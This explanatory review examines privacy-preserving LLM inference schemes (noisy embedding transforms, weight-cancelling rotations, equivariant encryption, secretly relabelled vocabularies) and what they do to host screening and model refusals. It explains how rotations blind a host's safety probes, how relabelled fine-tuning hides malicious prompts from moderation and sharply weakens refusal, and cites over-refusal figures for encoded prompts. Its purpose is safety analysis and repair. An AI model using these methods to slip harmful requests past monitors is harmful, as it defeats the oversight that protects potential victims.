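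Keeping the client's copy of the transform secret would not help. The pair trained several versions and tested each against the others, and the attacker recovered every token in all 42 combinations. The directions seem to depend more on the network's design and training recipe than on the individual copy. A host that knew the recipe could probably train its own version, since it already has the model and the pair needed only one graphics processor.

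The result does not cover every transform. The pair tested with the noise turned off, and noise would affect all 5,120 dimensions, including those the displacement leaves unchanged. The Stained Glass Transform adds noise, so this experiment doesn't show that it would fail the same way. The attack might also fail against a displacement that changes every dimension, or against a transform with a secret key (covered in the next section). Cao and colleagues found that attackers succeeded every time against a version of OSNIP without a key.

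Other attacks can work even when the displacement isn't confined to a few directions. *DeepInvert* (2026) considers a host that imitates the client's transform on text it already has, then trains a model to undo the changes. The host can do this without the client's secrets, although its imitation may be imperfect.

### Screening the recovered text

If a host can recover every token, it can screen the prompt as it would screen raw embeddings, by first converting it back to text. A human reviewer could also read any prompts that the host's classifiers flagged. The transform would then give the client no privacy from the host, but it would still reduce the accuracy of the client's results.

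This might help safety, but the host would be reading prompts that its customers believed were hidden. It can't tell which prompts are harmful until it has read them, so it would have to recover the harmless ones too, and a company that screens this way might as well ask for plain text.

Recovery is also dependable only when the client uses the transform that the host expects. A malicious client might use a different one, and the host would then have no reason to trust the recovered text. In principle, the host could account for the displacement and then reject vectors that don't correspond to real tokens, but Roopa and Roopa did not test this.

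If the host can recover only part of a prompt, a text classifier designed for complete sentences may perform poorly on the reconstruction because words are missing or incorrect. The classifier's errors would add to the false alarms that screening already produces. The host would still learn some private information from each prompt, even if it learned too little to judge the request.

### What happens to refusal

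When the host can't recover the text, it depends more on the model's own refusals. No published study appears to have measured how often a model refuses malware requests after one of these privacy transforms. Nguyen and colleagues come closest, saying that the cloud must avoid responding to embeddings of harmful prompts, such as requests for malware, and calling this "a harder task than detecting harmful prompts". They leave it to future research and report no test.

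A transform could do well on the usual benchmarks even if it caused the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Roberts and colleagues tested general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and instruction following, and Roopa and Roopa used multiple-choice questions.

If refusal follows the same pattern as the broken multiple-choice answers, a transform would rarely change the model's response to a blatant request for ransomware, but it could often change the response to a borderline one. This is an inference and may not hold, because choosing one of four letters is a much simpler decision than whether to help someone. Changed responses to borderline requests would matter a great deal in security, where many legitimate requests are borderline. The model could help some criminals it would otherwise have refused and refuse some defenders it would otherwise have helped.

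Many refusals seem to be close decisions. Larsen, in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to every prompt under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts drew a refusal under some combinations and a helpful answer under others.

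Experiments on hidden states give direct evidence that noise weakens refusal. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to the hidden states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and gave it harmful prompts from HarmBench, a standard safety test. They scaled the noise to the normal variation in the hidden states, so a level of 0.08 means noise about 8% as large as that variation. The table shows the model's average accuracy on 11 general tasks and three measures of its response to harmful prompts: how often HarmBench's classifier judged an attack successful, how often Llama Guard 3 did, and how often the reply lacked a standard refusal phrase.

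| Noise in hidden states | General accuracy | Harmful (HarmBench) | Harmful (Llama Guard 3) | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Mildest tested | 65.0% | 14.2% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| 0.08 | 60.6% | 20.3% | 19.3% | 23.7% |
| 0.10 | 56.9% | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |
| Strongest tested | 51.8% | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |

At a noise level of 0.08, the model lost about a tenth of its general accuracy, while the attack success rate on HarmBench nearly doubled. Refusal was therefore more fragile than ability at this level. With the strongest noise, over half of the replies lacked a refusal phrase, but HarmBench's classifier counted only 23.3% of the attacks as successful, probably because the noise made many replies too incoherent to help an attacker. Malware has to work to do harm, so moderate noise may be more dangerous than strong noise.

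These figures do not show how much a privacy transform would weaken refusal. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the model's hidden states, whereas a client alters only the input embeddings and can use a transform trained to preserve the model's predictions. The Qwen transform lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, less than the mildest noise in the table, which lowered it by 2.8 points and raised the attack success rate on HarmBench by 3.5 points. If refusal and accuracy declined together as they did under noise, the transform would weaken refusal only slightly, but nobody has tested whether they do.

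Noise in the embeddings can even make a model safer. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, used it to defend Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B against jailbreaks. Their system makes ten noisy copies of a prompt and runs the model on each. It chooses each of the first 20 tokens of the reply by a vote across the copies, which is usually enough to determine whether the model will refuse. The model then finishes the reply from the original embeddings. This lowered the attack success rate.

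The result is good evidence that noise doesn't always weaken refusal, but it probably has little bearing on privacy transforms. Jailbreaks often depend on exact wording that noise can disrupt, but a plain request for ransomware doesn't. The voting also cancels some of the errors the noise introduces. A client couldn't safely send ten noisy copies to the host, because the host could average them, which would reduce the noise by a factor of about three and make the prompt easier to recover. The host also couldn't finish the reply from the original embeddings, because it never receives them.

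A transform's training may matter more than how far it moves the embeddings. Roopa and Roopa's network learned to preserve the model's predictions on general instructions, and Roberts and colleagues also trained theirs on a general collection of prompts. Neither objective specifically protects refusals. A designer could add harmful prompts to the training set, with refusals as the reference answers, so that the network learns to preserve refusals too. This seems a natural remedy, but it would need testing on borderline security requests, including harmless ones that the model should answer.

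PPFT and NOIR carry an additional risk because they retrain parts of the model. Liu and colleagues point to earlier research in which even harmless retraining weakened a model's safety behaviour. In NOIR, the client retrains and keeps the first and last layers, so the host can't check whether the complete model still refuses the requests it used to refuse.

Extra safety training can restore some of the safety that a model loses to noise. When Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 more steps of safety training, the attack success rate on HarmBench at the 0.08 noise level fell from 20.3% to 15.3%. A short further stage, which tested the model under small random changes to its weights, lowered the rate to 13.7%. That is still about twice the 7.0% rate for the same retrained model without noise.

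Because the model may not refuse a harmful request, a host may want to check its output. Yoon and colleagues recommend filtering PPFT's replies, and the host in the Qwen design can also read the reply. NOIR sends the model's final vectors back to the client, which turns them into code locally. If someone used NOIR to write ransomware, the host would see neither the request nor the program.

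## Secret relabelling and rotation of prompts

A keyed transform, unlike random noise, scrambles a prompt without losing information, so a client with the key can undo it exactly. An ordinary model can't interpret the scrambled prompt, so someone has to adapt the model to the key. If they have the model's weights, they can calculate changes to them that cancel the transform. Otherwise, they can retrain the model on scrambled text. The first method should leave the model's refusals almost intact, but models adapted by the second have become much less safe.

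### How a rotation cancels out

Suppose the client rotates every embedding before sending it. A rotation turns all vectors together, so their lengths and the angles between them stay the same. If x is an embedding written as a row of numbers and P is the matrix for the rotation, the host receives xP. Multiplying xP by Pᵀ (P with its rows and columns swapped) gives back x, because PPᵀ = I, the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged.

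Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying vectors by matrices of weights. If a layer normally computes xW, the person preparing the model can replace W with PᵀW:

(xP)(PᵀW) = x(PPᵀ)W = xW

The layer produces the same result from the rotated vector as from the original. Using PᵀWP instead gives xWP, the correct result in rotated form, so the hidden states passed between layers can stay rotated throughout the model.

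Some steps are not matrix multiplications. Rescaling a vector by its length still works after rotation, because rotation doesn't change the length. Activation functions are harder to handle because they act on each number separately. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 90 degrees first gives (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, but the correct answer in rotated form would be (0, 1). A designer can undo the rotation just before this step and shuffle the order of the numbers instead. The function treats every position alike, so shuffling its inputs only shuffles its outputs in the same way.

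If the arithmetic is exact, the changed model gives every next token the same score as the original. If the original refuses to write ransomware but agrees to write a detector for it, the changed model does too. Refusal carries over because it is part of the function the model computes, and only added noise or rounding can change it.

### Why the host's probe stops working

A host's probe is separate from the model, so changing the model's weights doesn't update the probe. Suppose hidden states have only two numbers. The request for ransomware produces x = (1, 0), and the request for a detector produces (0, 1). The probe has weights w = (1, 0). It multiplies each number in the hidden state by the matching weight, adds the results, and flags any score above 0.5. The ransomware request scores 1 and the detector request scores 0, so the probe correctly flags only the ransomware request.

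A 90-degree rotation turns the two hidden states into (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The old probe now gives the ransomware request a score of 0 and flags nothing. Rotating the probe the same way gives wP = (0, 1), which restores the original scores.

| Hidden states | Probe | Ransomware request | Detector request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 1 | 0 |
| Rotated 90 degrees | Original | 0 | −1 |
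| Rotated 90 degrees the other way | Original | 0 | 1 |
| Rotated either way | Rotated to match | 1 | 0 |

With the opposite rotation, the old probe flags the defender's request and passes the criminal's. If a host's customers all used different keys, the probe's verdicts would depend as much on the key as on the request.

The effect is at least as severe in a real model. With 5,120 numbers per hidden state, a random rotation leaves the old probe almost at a right angle to the direction it is supposed to detect. The cosine between them is typically about 1/√5120, or 0.014, so very little of the signal remains. The host's probe can't detect ransomware requests after the rotation, even though the model may still be refusing them.

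The client could give the host a rotated probe, wP, and keep the rest of P secret. In a model with thousands of dimensions, the host would learn how the rotation moves one direction and could compute one score per prompt. But the host would have to trust that the probe was the right one, and a malicious client would have a strong incentive to supply a different one.

### Covariant obfuscation

AloePri, the system by Lin and colleagues that gives the client a secret reshuffling of the vocabulary, applies this kind of cancellation to a whole model. It uses pairs of matrices that cancel each other but need not be rotations, and it shuffles the model's internal components where matrices alone would not work. The team calls the method covariant obfuscation because the data and the weights change together.

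The cancellation is approximate. Let f be the original model's output and f̃ the disguised model's output. The definition requires that

average distance between f̃(disguised prompt, disguised weights) and disguised f(prompt, weights) ≤ e

where e is a fixed error. Disguising the prompt and then running the model should give nearly the same result as running the model and then disguising its output. Errors can grow as they pass through the model. If one component has error e₁, the next has error e₂, and the next can magnify differences by a factor of at most M, their combined error is at most M·e₁ + e₂.

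Most of the error comes from noise that the client deliberately adds to the embedding table and the output layer. The host knows the public model, so without this noise it could compare the disguised embedding table with the original and work out the reshuffling. At the recommended setting, the noise in the embedding table is as large as the normal variation among its entries. With half as much noise, an attacker recovered over 30% of tokens.

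Despite this, the models keep most of their ability. Llama 3 8B lost an average of about 1.7 percentage points across five tests, and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus lost at most 3.5% on any test. One likely reason is that the client adds the noise only once, when it prepares the weights, so each token always has the same altered embedding. The system also adds little delay, with DeepSeek taking 172 milliseconds to produce its first token, compared with 166 normally.

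Without a graphics processor, the client took about nine minutes to prepare the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model and eight hours to prepare DeepSeek's. The client needs the original weights for this step, so the method suits open models. For closed models, Lin and colleagues suggest that the client could transform the weights inside sealed hardware or in encrypted form, but they have not tested either approach.

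The host receives the model from the client in disguised form, so it has no simple way to check that the model still has its original safety training. The host could insist on preparing the weights itself, but it would then know the key and could read the prompts.

None of the team's tests measured refusal. The paper describes one of them, IFEval, as a test of alignment, but it checks whether a model follows instructions about things like length and format. A model that obeyed every request, including harmful ones, could get a perfect score. DeepSeek's score fell only from 86.7% to 84.7%, but that is little evidence that it would still refuse to write ransomware.

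The limit on the average error doesn't guarantee that the model will still refuse the same requests either. A small error can reverse a close decision, and Larsen's experiments suggest that many refusals are close. A large drop in refusals seems unlikely because the loss of ability is modest, but testing this would require running harmful and borderline prompts through both versions of a model.

### Equivariant encryption

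Buban, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Encrypted Large Model Inference*, propose a similar method called equivariant encryption. It has two requirements. Decrypting an encrypted prompt p must return p, and the model's computation F must satisfy

decrypt(F(encrypt(p))) = F(p)

where the F on the left runs with changed weights. The method supports matrix operations and several common activation functions. Despite the name, it is not homomorphic encryption, whose security rests on well-studied mathematical problems. Its security rests on the huge number of possible transforms an attacker would have to consider.

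A "secure server" changes the weights once, before any prompts arrive. Buban and colleagues do not specify who would run it. This matters for safety because an independent operator could confirm that the original model had its safety training and give the host a matching probe. A host that ran the server itself might be able to learn the key.

The paper is also inconsistent about how much stays hidden. It says that hidden states never appear in plain form on the host's machine, but also that the method is fast partly because it leaves some complex operations unencrypted. Any values left in plain form could be useful to both a probe and a curious host.

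The team tested the method's speed and its fidelity, meaning how closely the changed model's confidence in its first token matches the original's. Fidelity was 99.999% for Llama 3.1 8B. The method caused no measurable slowdown when the model ran in vLLM with large batches of prompts. Three older, smaller text-classification models had fidelity between 88% and nearly 100%.

The Llama result is encouraging for refusal, because a model often begins to refuse within its first few words. However, the team tested only ordinary conversations, not harmful prompts. A near-perfect average on ordinary prompts could also hide a few large differences on unusual ones.

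### How well the key stays hidden

If the host can work out the key, it can read the prompts and screen them as text. Lin and colleagues aim to protect against attackers with limited means and do not claim to stop the strongest possible attacker. Comparing AloePri's disguised weights with the public ones recovered 4.8% of tokens for DeepSeek but 25% for Qwen3-14B.

Reusing a secret key can make it easier to find. In *When Shuffling Fails*, Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied KV-Cloak, which rotates and shuffles the intermediate results that a model stores while processing a prompt. When requests shared the same secrets, the team recovered every token from protected data, but not their order. A language model then put the tokens into a likely order, producing readable text close in meaning to the original prompts. When the system used fresh secrets, recovery no longer carried over from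 one request to another.

Yi and colleagues did not test AloePri, and their attack requires the attacker's requests to be encoded with the same secrets as the victim's. A client that never shares its key may therefore not be exposed to it. But changing an AloePri key means preparing the whole model again, so clients would probably keep each key for a long time.

The host can inspect more when less of the model is disguised. *ObfusLM* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system in which the client shuffles the vocabulary and disguises the embedding table and output layer, but not the layers between them. The system blends each token's embedding with those of similar tokens, so the host can't tell exactly which token the client sent.

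A host's existing probe might therefore still work on the middle layers, even though the host can't read the tokens. The blending and any retraining would change the hidden states somewhat, and the blending might blur small differences in meaning that the probe needs. The team warns that a curious host could also use these hidden states to learn what the prompt means. It offers a stronger version that disguises every layer, but the existing probe wouldn't work on that version.

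### Teaching a model a relabelled vocabulary

Many companies don't release their models' weights, so a client can't apply any of these calculations. *AlienLM* (Kim and Kang, 2026) describes a system for this situation. The client secretly pairs each token in the vocabulary with another and swaps them in every prompt. In a toy example from the paper, "come" becomes "world" and "here" becomes "cup", so "come here" reaches the host as "world cup". The reply uses the same substitutions, and the client reverses them.

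An unmodified model would take "world cup" literally. The client therefore teaches the model the relabelled language through the provider's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train their own version. All the training examples are relabelled too, so the provider can't read or screen them for harmful content.

The retrained models kept 81.7% to 87.4% of their average score on seven general tests. Llama 3 8B's average score fell from 64.8% to 52.9%. Retraining is essential, because relabelling alone reduced the models to less than 45% of their normal score. The retrained model also solved about 48% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of basic programming.

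In another experiment, access to the weights made the task much easier. Retraining Llama 3 8B on ordinary text, with no relabelling, lowered its average score from 64.8% to 62.4%. An older method that relabels tokens and adjusts the model's embeddings to match also scored 62.4%, while AlienLM scored 53.3%. Most of AlienLM's drop therefore comes from the model having to learn the new language through retraining, since neither retraining on ordinary text nor relabelling with matching embeddings lowered the score much.

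### What happened to the safety scores

Kim and Kang also ran eight safety tests, which makes AlienLM the most informative of these systems on whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Each test is scored from 0 to 100, and a higher score is supposed to mean a safer model. The table shows the scores for four of the tests and the average of all eight, before and after the change.

| Model | HarmBench | XSTest | WildJailbreak, harmful prompts | WildGuardTest | Average of eight |
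|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 84.7 → 55.0 | 96.9 → 75.3 | 80.5 → 7.4 | 5.2 → 28.8 | 70.5 → 42.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.4 → 43.4 | 92.2 → 72.7 | 13.9 → 2.6 | 15.1 → 31.1 | 54.7 → 40.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 93.4 → 59.1 | 94.0 → 76.4 | 25.1 → 1.8 | 9.2 → 34.5 | 45.7 → 41.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.8 → 44.1 | 90.0 → 75.1 | 42.4 → 3.3 | 10.4 → 35.0 | 56.2 → 39.3 |

Safety fell more than general ability, and resistance to jailbreaks almost disappeared. Gemma 2 9B kept 82% of its general ability but less than half of its HarmBench score. If that score is the share of harmful prompts that a model handles safely, Gemma 2 9B's failure rate rose from 7% to 56%, and Llama 3 8B's rose from about 15% to 45%.

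XSTest is the closest of these tests to the two ransomware requests, because it mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that look similar. XSTest scores fell by 15 to 22 points. The published figures don't separate the two kinds of error, so the models may have helped with more harmful requests, refused more harmless ones, or both.

The rise in WildGuardTest scores is probably misleading. Ordinary Llama 3 8B seems unlikely to be safe on 85% of HarmBench prompts but only 5% of WildGuardTest prompts. The numbers would make more sense if this column gave the share of unsafe replies. If so, the models became less safe on this test too, and the averages fell by more than the table shows.

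The average for Qwen 2.5 14B can also be misleading. The model lost 34 points on HarmBench, but its average fell by only 4.3, partly because its score on another test, TrustLLM, rose from 19.5 to 48.3.

Retraining alone can weaken refusal, so these results don't show that relabelling does. Kim and Kang tested the ability of a model retrained with ordinary text, but they did not run the safety tests on it. The relabelled models might have lost some or most of their safety even without any encoding. Separating the two causes requires controlled comparisons on the same weights, which the next section covers.

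Whatever the cause, a customer who uses AlienLM gets a model that is less likely to refuse, and the host can't read the prompts or the replies. Kim and Kang warn that people could misuse it to hide malicious content from moderation. They suggest adding safety examples to the training data or filtering prompts on the client's side, but leave both to future research.

### What the host can still observe

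A text classifier would be of little use on relabelled prompts. Kim and Kang gave GPT-5.1 up to 20 examples of relabelled text with translations and asked it to translate more. Its best results scored below 12 out of 100 on a standard measure of overlap with the correct text. A newer model might do better, but a guardrail would have to interpret every prompt, and each customer would have a different key.

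The client can choose to relabel only part of the vocabulary, which would leave some words readable to the host. Llama 3 8B kept 86% of its ability with 60% of the vocabulary relabelled, and 93% with 20% relabelled. But the system picks the tokens to relabel at random, so it might hide the words that distinguish a detector from ransomware, and it might leave details that the client wanted to protect readable.

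Probes on hidden states look more promising. Unlike AloePri, AlienLM doesn't rotate the hidden states, and the host runs the retrained model. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) found that probes could detect over 99% of harmful encoded prompts in models retrained on encoded text, including prompts in encodings that weren't in the probes' training data. Those encodings were simpler than a relabelling of the whole vocabulary, and false-positive rates ranged from low to moderate. No one appears to have tried such probes on AlienLM.

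Patterns of refusal could also reveal to the host the general kind of task a customer is working on, as Kim and Kang note. Refusals tend to be short and to use the same few phrases, and a fixed relabelling turns the same phrase into the same gibberish each time, so a host could notice that one account keeps receiving them. However, the host would only detect requests that the model had already refused. If the model fulfilled a request for ransomware, its reply would look like any other long reply containing code.

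## Why refusal carries over less well than ability

The models that Kim and Kang retrained on relabelled text lost more safety than ability, but either the relabelling or the retraining could have caused this. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, come closer to separating these two causes. They adapted models to an invertible, rule-based rewriting of text, then gave each adapted model the same prompts in plain English and in rewritten form. The weights are the same in both tests, so any general damage from retraining should also appear in the plain-English results.

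GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, kept most of its ability on rewritten text. It scored 90.0% on a science test, compared with 89.0% in plain English, and 88.0% on maths problems, compared with 83.0%. It lost about ten points on general knowledge. Its refusals carried over less well. After adaptation, it gave harmful replies to 13.3% of harmful prompts in plain English and 74.3% of rewritten ones. Before adaptation, it had given none in plain English, so about 13 points reflect a general weakening of refusal, and the other 61 appeared only on rewritten prompts.

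Refusal likely carries over less well because models learn language from a vast range of text, while their safety training covers a much narrower range, mostly in ordinary language. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, use the established term "mismatched generalization" for safety training that fails to extend to inputs a model can otherwise handle. For example, a model might write ransomware when asked in an encoding it has learned, but refuse the same request in English.

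This problem mainly affects systems where the model has to learn the encoding, such as AlienLM and PPFT, rather than systems like AloePri that adjust the weights to cancel the transform.

### Results with and without harmful examples

An important limitation of the main runs is that their adaptation data included some harmful examples, which a company that only wanted privacy would have no reason to include. Li and colleagues therefore ran versions with only harmless examples. They also tested two commercial models that learned the rewriting from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights.

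| Model | How it learned the rewriting | Harmful examples included | Harmful replies, plain | Harmful replies, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Retraining | Yes | 13.3% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | Retraining | Yes | 3.7% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Retraining | No | 1.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Examples in the prompt | Yes | 2.3% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Examples in the prompt | No | 1% | 11% |
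| Claude 4 Sonnet | Examples in the prompt | Yes | 0% | 12.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Examples in the prompt | No | 0% | 28% |

The Llama 3 8B result with only harmless examples is the most relevant to an honest customer. The model's scores on the three ability tests differed by no more than three points between plain and rewritten text, but it gave harmful replies to 40.3% of rewritten prompts. Harmful examples led to more harmful replies from Llama and Gemini but did not cause all of them. Claude gave more harmful replies without harmful examples, perhaps because having them in the prompt made it more cautious.

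Each figure comes from only 100 harmful prompts. At a rate of 43%, the margin of error is about plus or minus ten points, so the large increases are reliable but small differences between models are not. The team also tried 200 and 300 prompts and got similar rates, although the extra prompts were reworded versions of the first 100. A reply counted as harmful only if two language models both rated it harmful. A human reviewer checked 100 of the resulting labels for GPT-4.1 mini and agreed with 96.

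The pattern also appeared in larger models. Llama 3 70B rose from 2% to 63%, while its ability scores changed by at most three points. But ability doesn't always carry over. Qwen2.5-7B's score on maths problems fell from 75.0% to 4.7%. In three-turn conversations, the increase for Llama 3 8B was much smaller, from 12.7% to 15.3% after harmless-only adaptation.

Multiple-choice questions and harmful requests are such different tasks that losses on them are hard to compare. The team therefore wrote a harmless counterpart to each harmful prompt, keeping the subject and form. For example, they paired a request for an article on trafficking endangered species with a request for one on protecting them. The adapted GPT-4.1 mini fulfilled 99.0% of the harmless requests in plain English and 98.3% in rewritten form. It could still follow this kind of instruction almost perfectly, so its loss of refusal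 was not part of a general decline.

### What harmless retraining does to refusal

Retraining can weaken refusal even when a model still receives plain English. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, retrained eight chat models on harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model helped with rose by at least ten percentage points. Training on general instructions often weakened refusal, while training on maths problems or medical questions usually had little effect.

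Retraining therefore probably contributed to AlienLM's low safety scores. It doesn't fully explain Li and colleagues' results, because their harmless-only Llama model gave harmful replies to just 1.7% of plain prompts. The retraining might still have weakened refusal only for text that resembled the training data. The model saw many rewritten requests with helpful answers, so it may have learned to help whenever a request came in that form. Testing the same weights on plain text would not reveal this.

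A system that depends on retraining has to teach the model to answer encoded requests, so an honest client gets the combined effect of the encoding and the training. The distinction between the two matters less to that client than the outcome, but it does matter for fixing the problem. If the helpful examples are the cause, adding refusals to the training data might be enough to offset them.

### What happens inside the model

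A model could fail to refuse a harmful request because its hidden states don't represent the harm, or because they do but that information doesn't lead to a refusal. Probes can help distinguish these cases.

Li and colleagues trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts in plain English, then applied them to rewritten prompts without further training. They measured the probes' performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

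In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B (16 to 20 of 32), the probes' AUC was about 99% on plain prompts and 80% on rewritten ones. In the first eight layers, it was about 50% on rewritten prompts. The model seems to begin much of its interpretation of the rewriting in those early layers. When the team turned off the changes that adaptation had made to those layers, the model's success rate at recovering the original text fell from 85.3% to 2.3%.

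The signal of harm therefore seems to form later and less clearly on rewritten text. However, an AUC of 80% may understate how much information about harm is present, because the model might represent harm in a somewhat different direction after adaptation, which a probe trained on plain text would partly miss.

To test whether the weaker signal affects behaviour, the team ran the plain and rewritten versions of each harmful prompt. While the model answered the rewritten version, they replaced some of its activations, the values its components compute, with those from the plain version. Harmful replies fell from 52% to 2% in the model adapted on harmless examples, and from 68% to 8% in the one that had also seen harmful examples.

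The model can therefore still refuse when it receives activations like those from plain text. But the replacements may have restored the request's wording as well as the signal of harm, so the experiment doesn't isolate the part that failed. Replacing activations also isn't a practical fix, because it requires the plain prompt.

In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) changed how harmful prompts were split into tokens while leaving the text identical, and searched for splits that weakened refusal in OLMo-2-7B, an open model. The share of harmful prompts that a probe classified correctly fell from 100% to 31.7%. Another probe's accuracy at identifying the prompt's topic fell from 76.2% to 58.7%, still well above the 35% expected from always guessing the most common topic. Random splits of the same size reduced topic accuracy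 just as much, so the search had damaged the refusal signal in particular.

Wolf and colleagues then took 80 of the altered prompts that had produced unsafe replies and added the model's usual refusal signal to its hidden states. The model refused 78.7% of them, and only 5.0% of its replies were unsafe. A random change of the same size left 92.5% unsafe. As with the rewritten prompts, the model could still refuse, but the altered input often failed to trigger a refusal.

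In Cao and colleagues' models, by contrast, the signal of harm was strong at the end of the request, where a probe from before retraining still had an AUC of at least 99.87% in all 138 versions. The signal weakened at the last input token before the reply. There, in the versions with weakened refusal, the typical separation between harmful and harmless prompts fell to 38% of what it had been.

Other work also finds that a model can detect harm and still not refuse. In *SafeDepth* (2026), 62 of 200 harmful prompts produced a positive danger signal at layer 20 and still ended in a harmful answer. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that three coding models complied with most harmful requests after deliberate training on harmful examples, but that probes for harm on their later layers kept an AUC above 97%.

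Encoding a prompt can weaken the signal of harm, and retraining can make a model less likely to refuse even when the signal is strong. Both problems affect a host that relies on the model to refuse. If the host can run its own probe, the weaker signal is the main problem, because the host can block requests that the model would have answered.

### Models that refuse everything

A high refusal rate on encoded harmful prompts doesn't prove that a model is safe in any useful sense. The model may refuse every encoded prompt, or fail to understand any of them. The original GPT-4.1 mini gave no harmful replies to rewritten prompts, but it also answered none of the ordinary test questions correctly in that form. If a report included only the harmful prompts, the original would look much safer than the adapted version.

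Commercial filters can have the same effect. In the same test set-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 returned empty refusals for rewritten prompts. Li and colleagues attribute this to changes in the provider's filtering. Such filtering would stop a request for ransomware, but if the filter responds to the format, it would also stop every private request from an honest customer.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, measure the problem with a four-cell test. It uses harmful and harmless prompts on similar subjects, each in plain and encoded form, with 100 prompts per cell. The harm gap is

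refusal rate on harmful prompts − refusal rate on harmless prompts.

A perfect model would have a gap of 100 points, and a model that refuses everything or refuses nothing would have a gap of zero. The table gives results for two small open models that nobody had adapted to the encoding.

| Model | Form of prompt | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
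| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain | 92% | 10% | 82 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Encoded | 99% | 99% | 0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain | 92% | 11% | 81 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Encoded | 91% | 30% | 61 points |

Qwen looks better than Llama when harmless prompts are counted too, although Llama refuses slightly more of the encoded harmful ones. If the two ransomware requests were typical of the test, Llama would refuse both the criminal and the defender almost every time, while Qwen would refuse the criminal nine times in ten and help the defender seven times in ten.

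Part of the effect can come from the test itself. Encoded test prompts usually come with instructions explaining that the text is encoded and asking the model to work with it. When Zhang and colleagues put those instructions around plain text, Llama's refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 10% to 83%, while Qwen's barely changed. Most of Llama's over-refusal was therefore a reaction to the instructions. Someone testing a private system should use the same instructions, if any, that the system will use with customers.

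A test also has to check whether the model can read the encoding. Mistral-7B refused every prompt, harmful or harmless, in a second encoding that it could not read at all. Llama could read that encoding and had a harm gap of 18 points on it, so its gap of zero in the table does not hold for every encoding. The study covers only four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and its main comparison uses one encoding.

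Maskey and colleagues found signs of over-refusal in an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked only to decode messages, it exactly recovered 71% of harmless texts but only 46% of harmful instructions, averaged across four simple encodings. Because a model can decode a harmful instruction without carrying it out, they recommend judging the request and the eventual reply separately.

A private system built on retraining is more likely to refuse too little than too much, because the retraining is meant to stop the model from rejecting or misreading encoded text. But over-refusal could return if the developers then add too much safety training. Separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts would show which error lowered AlienLM's XSTest scores.

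### Safety training on encoded text

The most direct fix is to include refusals of encoded harmful requests in the training data. Li and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B by adding the same refusal examples in either plain or rewritten form. The plain examples lowered the rate of harmful replies to rewritten prompts only slightly, from 40.3% to 38.3%, while the rewritten examples lowered it to 8.3% with no noticeable loss on the ability tests.

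This is encouraging, but it is one result on a small model. The published figures for the repair don't include how often the model refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Some of the improvement could have come from refusing anything related to security, including requests from the person building a ransomware detector. A four-cell test of the repaired model would show whether this happened.

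General safety training may improve behaviour on encoded text but leave it about as far behind plain text as before. Zhang and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open model with released versions from three successive stages of training. Between the first stage and the last, the harm gap rose from 55 to 80 points on plain prompts and from 20 to 46 points on encoded ones, so the shortfall on encoded prompts hardly changed, from 35 points to 34. Most of the encoded improvement came from refusing fewer harmless prompts. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that extra refusals in plain text did little to reduce harmful replies to rewritten prompts.

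Another approach is consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a changed prompt as it would to the original. It can use the model's own behaviour on the original as the target, so nobody has to write refusals. Wolf and colleagues used it to train OLMo-2-7B on different token splits of the same text. The attack success rate fell from 40.0% to 2.0%, and the refusal rate on a set of safe prompts stayed near 7%. The trained models lost some accuracy on general benchmarks, and a smaller Llama model refused more safe prompts after training.

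The training needed both harmful and harmless prompts. With only harmless prompts, attacks still succeeded 31.5% of the time. With only harmful prompts, the model declined more than a third of ordinary instructions. In one version of the method, using fewer distinct prompts also made the model less robust, and adding more token splits of the remaining prompts did not make up for it. A short list of forbidden requests, repeated in many encodings, might therefore be a poor safety training set.

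Developers also have to choose whether to make the model's outputs or its inner activations consistent. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, found that matching outputs protected better against jailbreaks, while matching activations had almost no effect on refusals of harmless prompts. Wolf and colleagues found no clear difference between the two in protection against altered token splits. Neither study tested a secretly relabelled vocabulary, which changes the input far more.

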